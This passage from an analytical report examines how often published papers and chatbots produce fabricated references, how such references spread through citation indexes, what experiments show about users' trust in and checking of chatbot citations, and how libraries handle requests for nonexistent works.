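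For the *Nature* analysis, Naddaf and Quill worked with Grounded AI, the reference-checking company that Joe Shockman runs. The company sampled equal numbers of publications per month from five large publishers. It ranked them by how many serious reference problems they had and how closely these resembled the errors in 20,000 papers that it had generated with two AI models. *Nature*'s journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious publications. In 65 they found at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist, in 22 the references were genuine, and 13 remained unclear. With about 7 million scholarly publications in 2025, the same proportion would give

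65/4,000 × 7,000,000 ≈ 114,000

publications, which *Nature* reported as more than 110,000. The calculation treats the other 3,900 or so publications in the sample as clean, although the software had found some risk in a few hundred of them. It also assumes that the rest of the world's publishers resemble five big ones, which probably have more money for checking references.

Xu and colleagues examined 2.2 million references in papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security. Software flagged 2,530 of them, and a team of 16 people spent about a month looking for them by hand. They confirmed 739 as invalid, so about 70% of the flagged references were false alarms. They could not trace 603 of the invalid references, and the other 136 were corrupted references to real works. Invalid references affected 1.07% of papers, or 0.86% if only the untraceable ones count.

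### Why the figures differ

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in units and years. A paper contains dozens of references, so the share of papers with a fabricated reference is normally much higher than the share of references that are fabricated. The 1.07% figure is also an average over six years, three of them before ChatGPT had any influence. Xu and colleagues found invalid references in 0.89% of papers from 2020 to 2024 and in 1.61% of papers from 2025. With the earlier years as a baseline, following the method of Zhao and colleagues, the increase is 0.72 percentage points, or about 105 of the 14,607 papers from 2025.

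The 1.61% matches *Nature*'s 1.6% for the same year only by coincidence. Xu and colleagues included corrupted references and the ordinary human mistakes that make up the baseline. Naddaf and Quill did not count anything in the publications below their top 100.

The two audits that used PubMed Central differ much more. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 fabricated references there in August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years. Topaz and colleagues covered only the open-access part of the archive, but the rates also differ sharply. Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. With about 39 checked references per paper, that is roughly 0.013% of references, about a twentieth of the 0.27% that Zhao and colleagues report for August.

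The requirement for a PubMed number probably explains much of this. A nonexistent work has no PubMed number, so a fabricated reference can carry one only if a person or a program has given it another work's number. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) pointed out that few journals ask authors for these numbers. Software at the publisher or at PubMed Central usually adds them, and the reader suspects that it sometimes matches an invented reference to a vaguely similar real article. If so, the *Lancet* audit detected only the fabrications that this software had wrongly matched to real articles. Fabrications that matched nothing would be among the 23% of references that Topaz and colleagues set aside, along with most of the books and websites.

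The same reader searched reference lists for entries credited to both a "J. Doe" and a "J. Smith", and reported more than 300 suspicious articles. One, in a materials science journal that PubMed does not index, had at least nine references that the reader judged to be invented, with DOIs that did not resolve. The *Lancet* figures are therefore best read as a minimum. The twelvefold rise in the fabrication rate is more informative, because Topaz and colleagues applied the same method to every year. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), they acknowledge that increased paper mill activity and changes in what the archive indexes may have contributed to the rise.

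Estimates also depend on what counts as a fabricated reference, as two studies of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, show. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, analysed 100 fabricated references in 53 papers from the 2025 conference, about 1% of accepted papers. The round number suggests a list of known cases rather than a full count. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, report that about one in twenty papers from the same conference had at least two likely fabrications. They also counted references that paired a real title with a substantially wrong author list. A librarian could still find those works, and many of the references would be classed as corrupted under the definitions used here.

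Software can also badly miscount fabricated references. In the first version of a study of 50 survey papers about language models, İlter reported that 17% of the references could not be resolved. İlter (2026) re-examined the same papers in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* and found that none of the 939 references behind that figure was fabricated. Among other faults, the original program had added stray text to the ends of valid DOIs and extracted no references from 16 of the papers. Using the papers' source files instead of PDFs, İlter found 13 fabricated references among 9,012 (0.14%), nine of them in papers from which the first program had extracted nothing. Zhao and colleagues are less exposed to such errors, because a program that misreads PDFs at a constant rate raises *u* and *b* equally.

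Zhao and colleagues' method seems the best of the four for estimating the total, since it includes references without identifiers and subtracts ordinary errors. It would still miss references that attach invented authors to a real title.

### Mostly sound bibliographies

Waite's article was an extreme case. CIDRAP reports that 91% of the affected papers in the *Lancet* audit contained only one or two fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues found that most of the growth came from papers with a small share of unmatched references. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% unmatched references rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. A patron is therefore more likely to find an invented work in a list that is otherwise real, and locating the first few items is little evidence that the next one exists.

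Review articles, which summarise the research on a subject, are a particular worry for libraries because readers use these articles to find references. Topaz and colleagues found 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 reviews, compared with 10.6 per 10,000 papers of other types.

The invented works also tend to be credited to believable authors. On arXiv, Zhao and colleagues found that the real researchers they could match to names in fabricated references had published 68.8% more than those credited in comparable real references.

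Still, most references in journal articles are real, including most of the ones that are hard to find. At PubMed Central's rate of 0.27%, 2.7 of every 1,000 references would be fabricated. If, as before, patrons find nine in ten real works themselves and a librarian finds 95% of the rest, about 5 real works would also remain unfound. An item that neither could find would then have about a 65% chance of being real. At SSRN's rate of 1.91%, the chance would be only about 20%. These rates are based on where the citing papers appeared, not on where the cited works were supposedly published.

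Waite had stronger evidence than a failed search because she had checked the journal issues themselves. The two missing items were also from the same bibliography, which was further evidence because fabrications also cluster within published papers (11 of the 13 İlter found were in two papers).

### How many fabrications journals remove

Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions in PubMed Central. They estimate that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained in the published versions. Shockman, however, told Naddaf and Quill that his company's software flags about ten times as many potentially problematic references in submitted manuscripts as in published work, which suggests that publishers stop a large proportion of them.

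Both can be right, because Zhao and colleagues followed only preprints that a journal eventually published. Their sample excludes manuscripts that editors rejected because of their references. Suppose authors submit 100 manuscripts with one fabricated reference each, and journals reject 88 of them. If 85% of the references in the other 12 remain after editing, about 10 are published. Journals would then have stopped about 90 of the 100 fabricated references, but removed only about 2 from the papers they accepted.

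Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. She checks suspicious entries by hand and bars the authors from resubmitting the work to her journal. They can still send it to another journal, where a less careful editor may accept it.

Shockman's comparison is weaker evidence than the 85.3% figure. It concerns flagged references, many of which may be false alarms, and the publishers who try his software may not be typical. His company also sells screening to publishers. The 85.3% figure is uncertain too, because some of the unmatched references in the preprints may have been real works that no editor had reason to remove. But a reader sees only what a journal has accepted, and the figure from Zhao and colleagues is more relevant to that.

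Preprint servers show a similar pattern. Zhao and colleagues also examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025 the fabrication rate in these was 2.2%, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. The moderators do not systematically check references, so they presumably rejected many of these manuscripts for other faults. An estimated 78.8% of the fabricated references were still in accepted manuscripts, because moderators accept far more manuscripts than they reject.

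Fabricated references usually remain in papers after publication. When Topaz and colleagues did their audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the affected papers, according to Retraction Watch. Topaz thinks a correction is often enough when one or two invented references are incidental to the findings. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, argued in a commentary that journals should retract such papers. Either a correction or a retraction would help libraries, as long as the notice identifies the false references.

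### From bibliographies into search tools

Fabricated references in published papers also affect the tools that people use to check references. Tay explains that a citation index collects scholarly works, extracts their references, tries to match each reference with a work it already contains, and adds up the matches. When a reference has no match, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar appear to leave it out, while Google Scholar may create a placeholder record and count citations to it like those to any other work.

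Tay suspects that Google Scholar creates a placeholder only when several works cite the same thing, which would keep out most fabrications that appear once. Placeholders can also stand for real works, and these look the same as placeholders for fabricated ones. Xu and colleagues found a reference to a paper on detecting tampered computer chips, supposedly from 2018, that existed only as a Google Scholar citation record. The volume and page numbers did not fit the journal, and the paper was not in its archives, yet a consistent group of researchers kept citing it. Xu and colleagues counted it as untraceable, but they suspect that such references may point to internal or restricted papers.

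Library software can then make the invented work look available. The request links that Tay describes on publishers' platforms use a program called a link resolver, which sends a reference's details to the reader's library whether or not the work exists. The first person to notice the problem may therefore be the staff member searching for a library that owns the work.

Chatbots that search the web can also appear to confirm a fabricated reference. Google Scholar blocks most automated visitors, so a chatbot usually can't read the placeholders directly. But Tay thinks their contents leak out through library discovery systems, reference managers and academic social networks. Papers that cite the invented work are often on the web too. In his test with the Bluesky paper, a page that cited it misled the free version of ChatGPT, and the paid version recognised the fake only when it found the supposed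 authors' post. Most invented works have no such denial for a chatbot to find.

Invented references could spread in a loop. An author publishes one, a search tool lists it, a chatbot or a careless reader relies on the listing as evidence that the work exists, and another author cites it. Many researchers have habits that would keep the loop going. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 41.5% of the 94 respondents said they paste in ready-made references without checking them, and most of those asked how they prepare references said they use Google Scholar's "Cite" button.

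Xu and colleagues also found a mistake that had spread in this way. Sixteen papers at three conferences cited a well-known paper on image recognition, *AugMix*, under the same wrong title, and Google Scholar showed 220 citations to that title. The researchers traced the likely source to OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers, where the button for copying the reference supplied the wrong title. The reference was a corrupted version of a real one, and the error need not have involved a chatbot.

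It is less clear that wholly invented works spread much by copying. The ten most repeated invalid references that Xu and colleagues list account for only 48 of their 739, and at least some of those are garbled versions of real works. The references to the Bluesky paper also differed too much from one another for most of them to be copies. Google Scholar may have grouped some of these variants under one record, in which case its count of 43 overstates the amount of copying.

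The placeholders are nevertheless becoming more common. Zhao and colleagues measured how many references are to nonexistent publications that Google Scholar already lists as cited in other papers. The rate has risen steeply since 2024 in all four of their collections. This may also cause them to undercount fabrications, because their software accepted a title as valid if Google Scholar consistently showed several papers citing it. A fabrication that spread widely enough would not be counted.

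Zhao and colleagues also worry about a slower loop, in which developers train new models on papers with fabricated references and the models learn to repeat them. Tay doubts this will happen because any one invented reference is a tiny fraction of the training text. In the biomedical test, the 26 models rarely repeated the published fabrications, which supports Tay for now.

Search tools built on OpenAlex or Semantic Scholar have so far returned few fabricated references. In 2026 Tay ran 50 references each from Consensus and Undermind through an automatic checker. It flagged seven as suspicious, but all seven were real works with faulty details. With no fabrications found among 100 references, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Tay warns that these tools would lose their protection if the indexes began to take in fake records by accident.

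### Machine-written works that do exist

A book or article that a chatbot wrote is a real work once someone has published it. It can have a DOI, a catalogue record and a place in a journal's table of contents, so a librarian who follows the search sequence will find it and correctly report that it exists, but this doesn't show that it is reliable. Tay mentions a Springer Nature book on machine learning that the publisher retracted after it could not verify 25 of the 46 references. Anyone who requested the book could have got a copy, but requests for many of the works it cited would probably have failed.

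Topaz and colleagues found signs of paper mills in some of the affected articles. In 2025 the same two people were core co-authors of 11 papers in one surgical journal, with 15 fabricated references on subjects as different as gene editing and gut bacteria. All 11 papers exist, so another author could cite any of them with an accurate reference.

Libraries also acquire machine-written material by accident. Earlier in 2026, Emily Zerrenner and her colleagues at Salisbury University described how they had bought some. Ball (2026), in *"AI slop" in Library Databases*, describes an item that no librarian had chosen. She had asked students in the university course she teaches on AI to find a credible source. One chose a web article that she considered plainly machine-written, and explained that it had to be credible because it was in the library catalogue.

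The article had reached the catalogue through ABI/INFORM and Nexis Uni, two large databases of business and news material. A library that subscribes to such a database gets whatever the vendor includes. When Ball and her colleagues complained, LexisNexis, which runs Nexis Uni, replied that the database contains no AI content. They had received no answer to their questions from ABI/INFORM when she wrote. Ball cannot prove that a machine wrote the article, because it carries a person's name and she is judging by how it reads. LexisNexis would find it just as hard to prove that none of its articles are machine-written.

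## What the requests show about users' trust in chatbots

Ball's student trusted a web article because a library catalogue listed it. Trusting what a catalogue lists usually serves students well, because most of it is usable. Trust calibration is how closely a person's reliance on a source matches how often that source is right.

Suppose a chatbot supplies 100 references, of which 80 are real and 20 are fabricated. The table compares four ways of using them. In one, the user checks the 30 references she doubts. For illustration, we assume that these 30 include 16 of the 20 fabrications and that her checks are always correct.

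| What the user does | Real references kept | Fabricated references kept | Real references discarded | References checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts all of them | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts none of them | 0 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Accepts 80 at random | 64 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Checks the 30 she doubts | 80 | 4 | 0 | 30 |

A user can trust this chatbot too much, by accepting every reference, or too little, by accepting none. Accepting 80 of the 100 references at random matches the number that are real, but it leads to 32 mistakes, compared with 20 for accepting everything. A well-calibrated user therefore has to rely more on the references that are more likely to be real. Her doubts have to be better than guesses, because checking 30 references at random would have caught about six fabrications instead of 16.

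Believing that a reference is real is different from using it unchecked. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of experiments on AI advice, distinguishes scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). A student who is sure that an article exists may still look for it because she has to read it. A classmate who trusts the chatbot less may rely on it more, pasting a doubtful reference into an essay because the essay is due in an hour.

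### From requests to over-trust

Librarians and journalists often treat requests for nonexistent sources as evidence about chatbot users in general. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Patrons ask libraries for sources that chatbots have invented.
2. When a librarian reports that such a source does not exist, some patrons dispute it.
3. Therefore, users trust chatbots too much.

Gizmodo reaches much the same conclusion, that too many people now consider chatbots more trustworthy than humans.

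Some patrons who ask for nonexistent sources never trusted a chatbot. People who wanted *Tidewater* because of the "Heat Index" supplement had believed a newspaper, and the psychologist who went to Waite for help had believed a journal. Readers could make the same mistake before ChatGPT. According to Gizmodo, a professor at Middlesex University found in 2017 that at least 400 papers cited "The art of writing a scientific article", a nonexistent paper whose reference was essentially filler text. Anyone who asked a library for it would have been trusting the papers that cited it.

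Requesting a work also checks whether it exists. One person whose post Gizmodo reproduces believed ChatGPT enough to go to a bookshop for an old French book on metaphor it had mentioned, and learned from the trip that the book did not exist. Some patrons at Michigan State University, according to WKAR, come to the library specifically to verify an answer they already have. Others want to read the work and discover the fabrication when they ask for it. The people who rely most heavily on a fabricated reference cite it without ever looking for it, so they have no reason to contact a library.

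Requests can increase because users have become more careful. Suppose chatbots give the people in one town 1,000 fabricated references in a year. If people ask the library for one in ten, staff receive 100 requests. If people start to ask for three in ten, staff receive 300 and might well conclude that the town has become more gullible. Learning that chatbots invent sources could raise or lower the number of requests, because it gives people less faith in chatbots but more reason to ask a librarian.

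Librarians see few of the real references, because patrons find most of those themselves. If a patron has found nine of a chatbot's references and the librarian has tested only one, which turned out not to exist, each has some reason to think the other misjudges chatbots.

Even a perfectly calibrated user would sometimes request an invented work. If she is 90% confident in each of her references, about one in ten will not exist. To show that a user trusts the chatbot too much, a researcher would have to compare her confidence with the share of all her references that exist, including those she never asked a library for.

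### Patrons who dispute the answer

There is much less evidence that patrons argue with librarians than that they request nonexistent sources. The main account comes from Alison Macrina, executive director of the Library Freedom Project, who spoke to 404 Media in September 2025. In the passage that beSpacific reproduces, she says librarians have reported patrons getting defensive about the accuracy of a chatbot's recommendations, but she gives no figures or specific cases.

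Gizmodo misattributed a remark about such disbelief to Sarah Falls. It also ran a headline about librarians who were tired of people accusing them of hiding secret books, but the article quotes no librarian who had faced that accusation. The most likely source of the headline is a sentence in which the ICRC assures researchers that being unable to find a document does not mean the ICRC is withholding it. Archivists may well have written that sentence after a complaint, though they do not mention one. Gizmodo also reproduces a post in which Huddersfield Exposed, a local history site, reports a milder reaction from people who start their research with a chatbot. They wonder why they can't find anything to back up what it told them.

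A patron who disputes a librarian's answer that a work doesn't exist may be at least partly right. The patron who asked Rebecca Schneider for "Chicago in Black and White" had the wrong title, but there was a real book to find, so he would have been partly right if he had insisted that it existed. Someone who took a reference from a dependable publication also has good reason to keep asking, because a library can easily miss a real work.

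It would be a much clearer sign of over-trust if a patron still believed an article existed after a librarian showed her the journal issue, with other articles on the cited pages. Macrina and the others do not describe how librarians explained their results or what the patrons did next. Disputes are also memorable. If a librarian tells 50 patrons that a source does not exist and 49 thank her, she will probably best remember the one who argued.

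### The Library Freedom Project's survey

Macrina also told 404 Media that, according to early results from a survey, patrons were growing more trusting of their preferred AI tool and its answers. The fullest account of the survey so far appears to be *Using Stories from the Library Community to Build AI Policy* (Wilson, 2026), the slides of a talk at a conference in Maryland in May 2026. The survey drew 555 responses in three weeks. It ran in September and October 2025, so Macrina was describing very early results.

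All the respondents were library workers, so the survey measures what staff think about patrons. Asked how AI was affecting patrons, they mentioned "unquestioning belief in AI summaries", hallucinated materials and less willingness to ask librarians for help. Wilson lists these answers without percentages, so it is unclear how many respondents gave each one. Of the respondents themselves, 85.9% were concerned about inaccuracy and hallucinations. The project still planned to release an analysis of the results.

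The respondents also chose themselves. In *LFP*, a post to an online group for academic librarians, Guild (2025) quoted the project's invitation, which described the survey as sceptical of AI and focused mostly on potential harms. It advised anyone who wanted a survey about "how great AI is" to look elsewhere. A librarian whose patrons used chatbots sensibly had little reason to respond. The survey shows that library workers in many places have noticed patrons accepting AI answers too readily, but it cannot show how common this is. A single survey also cannot establish that patrons are *growing* more trusting.

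One of the survey's findings suggests that patrons don't trust all AI. Respondents thought patrons had become more likely to disregard the library's reference chat because they took it for AI, and Macrina said that librarians felt patrons treated them like robots there. These patrons may still trust ChatGPT, since people can trust a product they use every day without trusting an unfamiliar one.

### How often users check

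Most chatbot users say they check at least some answers. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 American adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. Only 39 said they never verified its answers, 14 said they always did, and the other 947 said they sometimes did. Their most common methods were looking for more information online, reviewing the sources the chatbot gave and seeing what other people had said. On average, respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that they assume an answer is accurate until proven otherwise.

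If these reports are accurate, most users behave more like the person who checks the references she doubts than the one who accepts everything. But "some of the time" could mean checking one answer a year or nearly all of them, and people tend to overstate their good habits.

Researchers who recorded what people did saw much less checking. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) invited 303 people to ask a GPT-4 chatbot ten questions of their own. Some participants got answers without citations. Others got answers with one or five citations, shown as small numbers that revealed a web address when the mouse passed over them. Participants checked a citation in only 193 (9.8%) of the 1,976 answers that had any. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 checked at least once, and they checked an average of 2.3 answers out of ten.

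Even this overstates how often people verified an answer, because Ding and colleagues counted a glance at the address as a check. On the other hand, their example question was how far the earth is from the moon, and a person can reasonably accept GPT-4's answer to that without looking at the source. The same habit would work poorly for references that a chatbot has written from memory. If 20 of 100 references are fabricated and a user checks ten of the 100 at random, she can expect to catch two of the 20.

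Participants in a smaller experiment had more reason to check references. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, explicitly asked 12 undergraduates at one university to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, as they were in July 2025. The students mostly did so without opening the sources. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but the students moved the mouse over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. They still rated their satisfaction with most of the chatbots above four out of five. Twelve students are too few for reliable percentages, and a student can read a link's text without touching it.

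Researchers are not much more careful with references, although finding and citing sources is part of their job. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 41.5% of 94 respondents said they copy reference entries without checking them, and 17.3% of those who use AI tools said they cite AI-suggested papers without reading them. Of the 30 who review papers for journals or conferences, 76.7% said they do not check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected that a reference was fake. Nearly three-quarters of all respondents thought peer review was ineffective at catching citation errors, so many of them were relying on it despite their doubts.

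The 41.5% figure is poor evidence of trust in chatbots, however. Many of the references researchers copy come from Google Scholar or a publisher's website, and Simkin and Roychowdhury's study of misprints showed that people copied references without checking them before ChatGPT. Someone who never checked references from a colleague's bibliography may treat a chatbot's references the same way, without having any opinion about chatbots. This habit was fairly safe when the copied works nearly always existed, but it is riskier with chatbots because they can invent references.

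### What citations do to trust

Citations let users check an answer, but they also make it look more reliable to people who don't check. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 American adults answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Participants rated each answer for qualities such as accuracy and believability. Adding reference links raised their trust just as much when the links were broken or invented as when they were valid. The effect was stronger among people without a college degree.

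Ding and colleagues also found that citations raised trust, and that five raised it no more than one. Unlike Li and Aral, they found that bad citations raised trust less than good ones. The studies probably disagree because they used different kinds of bad citations. Ding and colleagues took theirs at random from other participants' questions, so a glance could show that a citation had nothing to do with the answer. When participants looked at these random citations, they rated their trust in the answers at 7.55 out of ten on average, which was not statistically significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. Looking therefore seems to have removed the increase in trust, although people who were already suspicious may have been more likely to look.

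A fabricated reference to a book or article is more like the invented links in Li and Aral's experiment. It fits the subject and usually names a believable author, so users can't tell at a glance that it is fake. Few try to obtain the work, which they would have to do to discover that it doesn't exist.

Chatbots still have reason to include citations. In the experiments that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, people relied less on incorrect answers when the answers came with sources, because sources make checking easier. Explanations without sources increased reliance on correct and incorrect answers alike. Citations seem to help people who open them and to mislead some of those who don't. Fabricated references must be worse on balance, since there is no source to open and a user learns something only if she notices that it doesn't exist.

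These experiments are better evidence of over-trust than the requests are. They include people who never check, and they compare reactions to good and bad citations. But they do not measure how often people in ordinary life cite a book or article that a chatbot invented, and none of them took place in a library.

### Warnings and expressed uncertainty

Users would need to check less if they could tell which answers were wrong. In an experiment by Warren and colleagues, 5,151 American adults each spent at least 30 seconds looking at a screenshot of one question and a chatbot's answer, which was either correct or incorrect. The incorrect answers advised watering a snake plant every day, got a simple physics calculation wrong, or gave a starting dose of the blood-pressure drug labetalol that was five times too high. On a scale from one to five, participants rated the accuracy of correct answers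 at 3.78 on average and incorrect ones at 3.63.

Many of the answers also carried a sign of the chatbot's confidence, such as a label or a percentage. Answers marked as high-confidence got an average rating of 3.77, and those marked as low-confidence got 3.62. The marked level of confidence affected people's ratings about as much as the answer's correctness did. Warren and colleagues had attached the signs to right and wrong answers alike, so they were not a reliable guide to correctness.

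People may also interpret the signs differently. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, and others took it to mean the share of the answer that was right. One assumed that a chatbot that sounded confident had already double-checked its answer, and a person who believes that will see no reason to check it.

Li and Aral found that colouring parts of an answer to show how certain the model was lowered users' trust. They conclude that this happens whether the model's confidence is high or low, but their design does not quite support that. Participants saw either low-certainty colouring alone or a mixture of high and low, never high-certainty colouring alone, so the low-certainty colouring could account for the whole effect. Trust fell less with the mixture, which is consistent with this explanation.

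General warnings have had little effect. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how far medical students followed the chatbot's diagnostic advice. In another, people became more sceptical of AI in general, but the false statements they read influenced them just as much. Telling people where a system tends to fail worked better, helping them detect errors in three kinds of task. This suggests that a warning that a chatbot often invents recent articles on narrow subjects would work better than a warning that it makes mistakes. Nobody appears to have tested this on references, and none of the studies Blanchard and colleagues reviewed compared people's scepticism across kinds of content.

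### Distrust of real sources

A warning that only lowers users' general trust in chatbots can do more harm than good. Suppose a user has 100 references, 80 of them real, and discards 30 at random after hearing that chatbots are unreliable. On average, she would discard 24 real works and six fabricated ones, a ratio of four to one. The ratio would be worse with a more accurate chatbot. If only 5% of its references were fabricated, she would discard 19 real works for each fabricated one.

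Experiments suggest that people sometimes distrust correct answers. Warren and colleagues cite one in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer made people less likely to accept wrong answers but also more likely to reject right ones. Li and Aral showed different people the same text, either as an AI answer or as ordinary search results, and those who thought it came from AI trusted it less on average. This finding was less robust than their others, because its statistical significance changed in one of their extra tests. But since the text was identical, any difference in trust means that at least one group trusted it too much or too little.

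Discovering an error can also lead people to overreact. When Warren and colleagues told participants whether the answer they had seen was correct, trust among those who had seen a sign of confidence rose by an average of 0.45 points after a correct answer and fell by 1.42 after an incorrect one. Participants had seen the chatbot answer only one question. Regular users have more to go on, but someone who receives a list of invented works may react in the same way. *How to Spot AI Hallucinations Like a Reference Librarian*, from the newsletter cardcatalogforlife, describes a client with 31 fake citations who asked whether to stop using AI for research altogether. The librarian who writes the newsletter advised against it, because a chatbot can still suggest search terms and lines of research to look up elsewhere.

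Friedman's *AI and Libraries* reports that the library scholar David Lankes thinks efforts to make people suitably sceptical of AI may be reaching a psychological limit, because nobody can question everything they encounter. He suggests that people may need relief from constant vigilance more than further instruction. This is an opinion, but it fits with how few citations people check in experiments. It also favours searching for a reference before citing it or spending money on it, but not when only skimming past it.

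Librarians can also become too suspicious, because many references that look fabricated are real. If a librarian tells a patron that a chatbot made up her reference, but it is actually a real report with a misspelled title, the patron may give up on a source she needs, and she will have good reason to doubt the librarian next time.

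## What libraries ask of users and teach them

When users don't check a chatbot's references, library staff often have to. Some libraries have rules that require users to do part of this work. Others focus on how staff respond to requests, or on teaching students to check references themselves.

### Rules for requests

The University of Essex Library in England warns on its interlibrary loan page that lists from AI software may include invented works, and that searching for these can waste a lot of staff time. It asks anyone who has generated such a list to verify that the works exist before requesting them. The notice is undated and includes no instructions for verifying a work. The library also says on this page that staff will not contact patrons about a request until the library has acquired the item. Read literally, this means that someone who requests an invented article will never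 learn why it didn't come.

Concordia University Chicago has a stricter rule. Under Klinck Memorial Library's *Interlibrary Loan (ILL) Requests*, a student who emails librarians an AI-generated list of more than five articles must have a one-on-one consultation before staff will fill any of the requests. The library's stated reason is that AI-generated references are fake, but even in 2023, more than 80% of GPT-4's references in Walters and Wilder's test were real. A better argument for the rule is that the articles on such a list usually share a topic, so one conversation about the topic may help the student more than a separate search for each article. But a student can easily avoid the consultation by sending five references at a time or not mentioning the chatbot.

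At Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI) in New York State, library staff must verify the citation in every request before they ask another library for the item, according to RPI Libraries' *Interlibrary Loan Service Tips*. If they can't, they contact the patron for more information. The rule applies wherever the patron found the reference, so it also covers invented references from a published article or a newspaper. The Essex notice doesn't cover these, because the patrons didn't generate them. However, RPI's rule leaves the checking to staff.

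The Library of Virginia planned to ask researchers to vet their sources, in addition to the disclosure request and time limit that Sarah Falls mentioned to Vergano in December 2025. A year later, it does not appear to have announced a disclosure rule or a time limit. Barry Trott, in a mid-2026 post on the library's blog, advises readers to verify whatever a chatbot tells them and describes the searches for nonexistent records as time-consuming and fruitless, but he mentions neither measure. Staff may have adopted them informally.

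Hagley's request resembles the ICRC's advice to start from the official catalogue. McQuirter asks anyone who has found something through a chatbot to look for it in Hagley's own databases, which cover archival inventories, the library catalogue, digitised material and museum objects. He also invites people to write to the reference staff with questions about what they find. This matters because a researcher who relied on the databases alone could conclude that one of Hagley's unprocessed acquisitions did not exist.

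### Limits on staff time

The main argument for a time limit is that patrons share the staff, so other patrons have to wait while a librarian searches for a letter that a chatbot invented. How much time a limit saves, and which patrons get less help because of it, depends on which requests it applies to.

Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that a librarian has five checks of four minutes each, and that each check finds 60% of the real items the previous checks missed. Her library receives 100 requests a week, ten of them for invented works. Patrons report that they got 20 of the references from a chatbot, and these 20 include all ten invented works.

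| Rule | Staff time per week | Real items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to five checks for every request | 794 minutes | 1 |
| Up to two checks for every request | 584 minutes | 14 |
| Up to two checks for chatbot references, five for the rest | 664 minutes | 2 |

Without a limit, the ten invented works take up 200 minutes, a quarter of the total. A limit on every search saves three and a half hours, but about 13 more people go without a real item that the library could have found. A limit on chatbot references alone saves a little over two hours, and only one or two more people go without one.

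The argument for asking patrons where a reference came from is strong, but it assumes that they answer honestly. Patrons have a reason not to mention a chatbot if doing so gets them a shorter search. A library could weaken that incentive by using the answer to decide which check to do first rather than how much help to give. If the reference came from a chatbot, a librarian would check the journal issue first, which can show within minutes that the reference is wrong.

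Requiring patrons to verify references themselves is hardest for those with the least experience of searching. Suppose a first-year student has 20 references, ten real and ten fabricated, and can find only four of the real ones. If she follows the Essex notice, she will drop the ten fabricated references, but also six works that the library might have obtained for her. A doctoral student with the same list might drop only one or two of the real works.

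The library would not notice these losses because the student never sends the requests. It would see fewer requests for nonexistent works and might conclude that the notice had worked. None of these libraries appears to have published figures from before and after it introduced its rule.

Referral is an alternative to both kinds of rule. Clayton State University's virtual reference policy sets no limit on the time staff spend with a patron online, but it lets them pass a question to a liaison librarian, who works with particular academic departments. Referral doesn't reduce the library's work, but it moves the search to someone who is more likely to recognise that a journal or an author is wrong for the subject.

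### Asking where a reference came from

A reference interview is the conversation in which a librarian works out what a patron needs. In June 2026, the staff of AskAway, the British Columbia chat service, presented its advisory committee with draft guidance on questions about AI. The draft advises staff to ask a patron, "Can you tell me more about how you found out about this resource?" (AskAway, 2026). Asking directly whether the reference came from an AI could seem accusatory and make the patron defensive. Many students are unsure whether they may use AI for their assignments, so they might hear the direct question as the start of a misconduct case.

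AskAway cites no test of the two questions, but asking where the patron found a reference can also reveal sources that a yes-or-no question about ChatGPT would miss. These include a newspaper, a published article or a Google summary that the patron doesn't think of as a chatbot. If she found the reference in an article's bibliography, the librarian can look up the other entries, as Jessica Waite did. A library could also put the open question on its request form for everyone to answer, so that nobody is singled out.

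AskAway's draft also advises staff to acknowledge the patron's frustration and offer to search the library's databases for sources. An invented reference is useful in that search because it usually describes what the patron was hoping to find. For example, "The African American Dream: A Conceptual Framework", from AskAway's earlier guidance, contains usable search terms, and the journal and the author's actual papers may be relevant.

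A librarian handling that request could first tell the patron that the article is not in the 2009 issue and offer to help find others on the subject. She could then ask what the patron wanted from the article. Someone who needs a definition of the African American Dream for an introduction needs different reading from someone applying a theoretical framework to a novel. The answer also determines where to search, since a sociology database would suit the first patron better than the second.

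The replacement may still disappoint the patron. AskAway warns that invented references can seem uniquely well suited to a patron's needs, and quite possibly nobody has written the article she wants. In that case, the librarian can explain that the patron will probably have to combine two or three works that each cover part of the topic. AskAway also tells staff to emphasise the help they can give rather than what they can't do. That is good advice as long as the patron leaves knowing that the reference is wrong, because otherwise she may cite it.

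Under the same draft, staff are to label chats about AI with "AI Literacy", "Bot", or both. Neither tag distinguishes a request for an invented article from a question about whether an instructor allows ChatGPT. With a third tag for invented references, AskAway could produce the kind of count that libraries currently lack.

### Professional guidance

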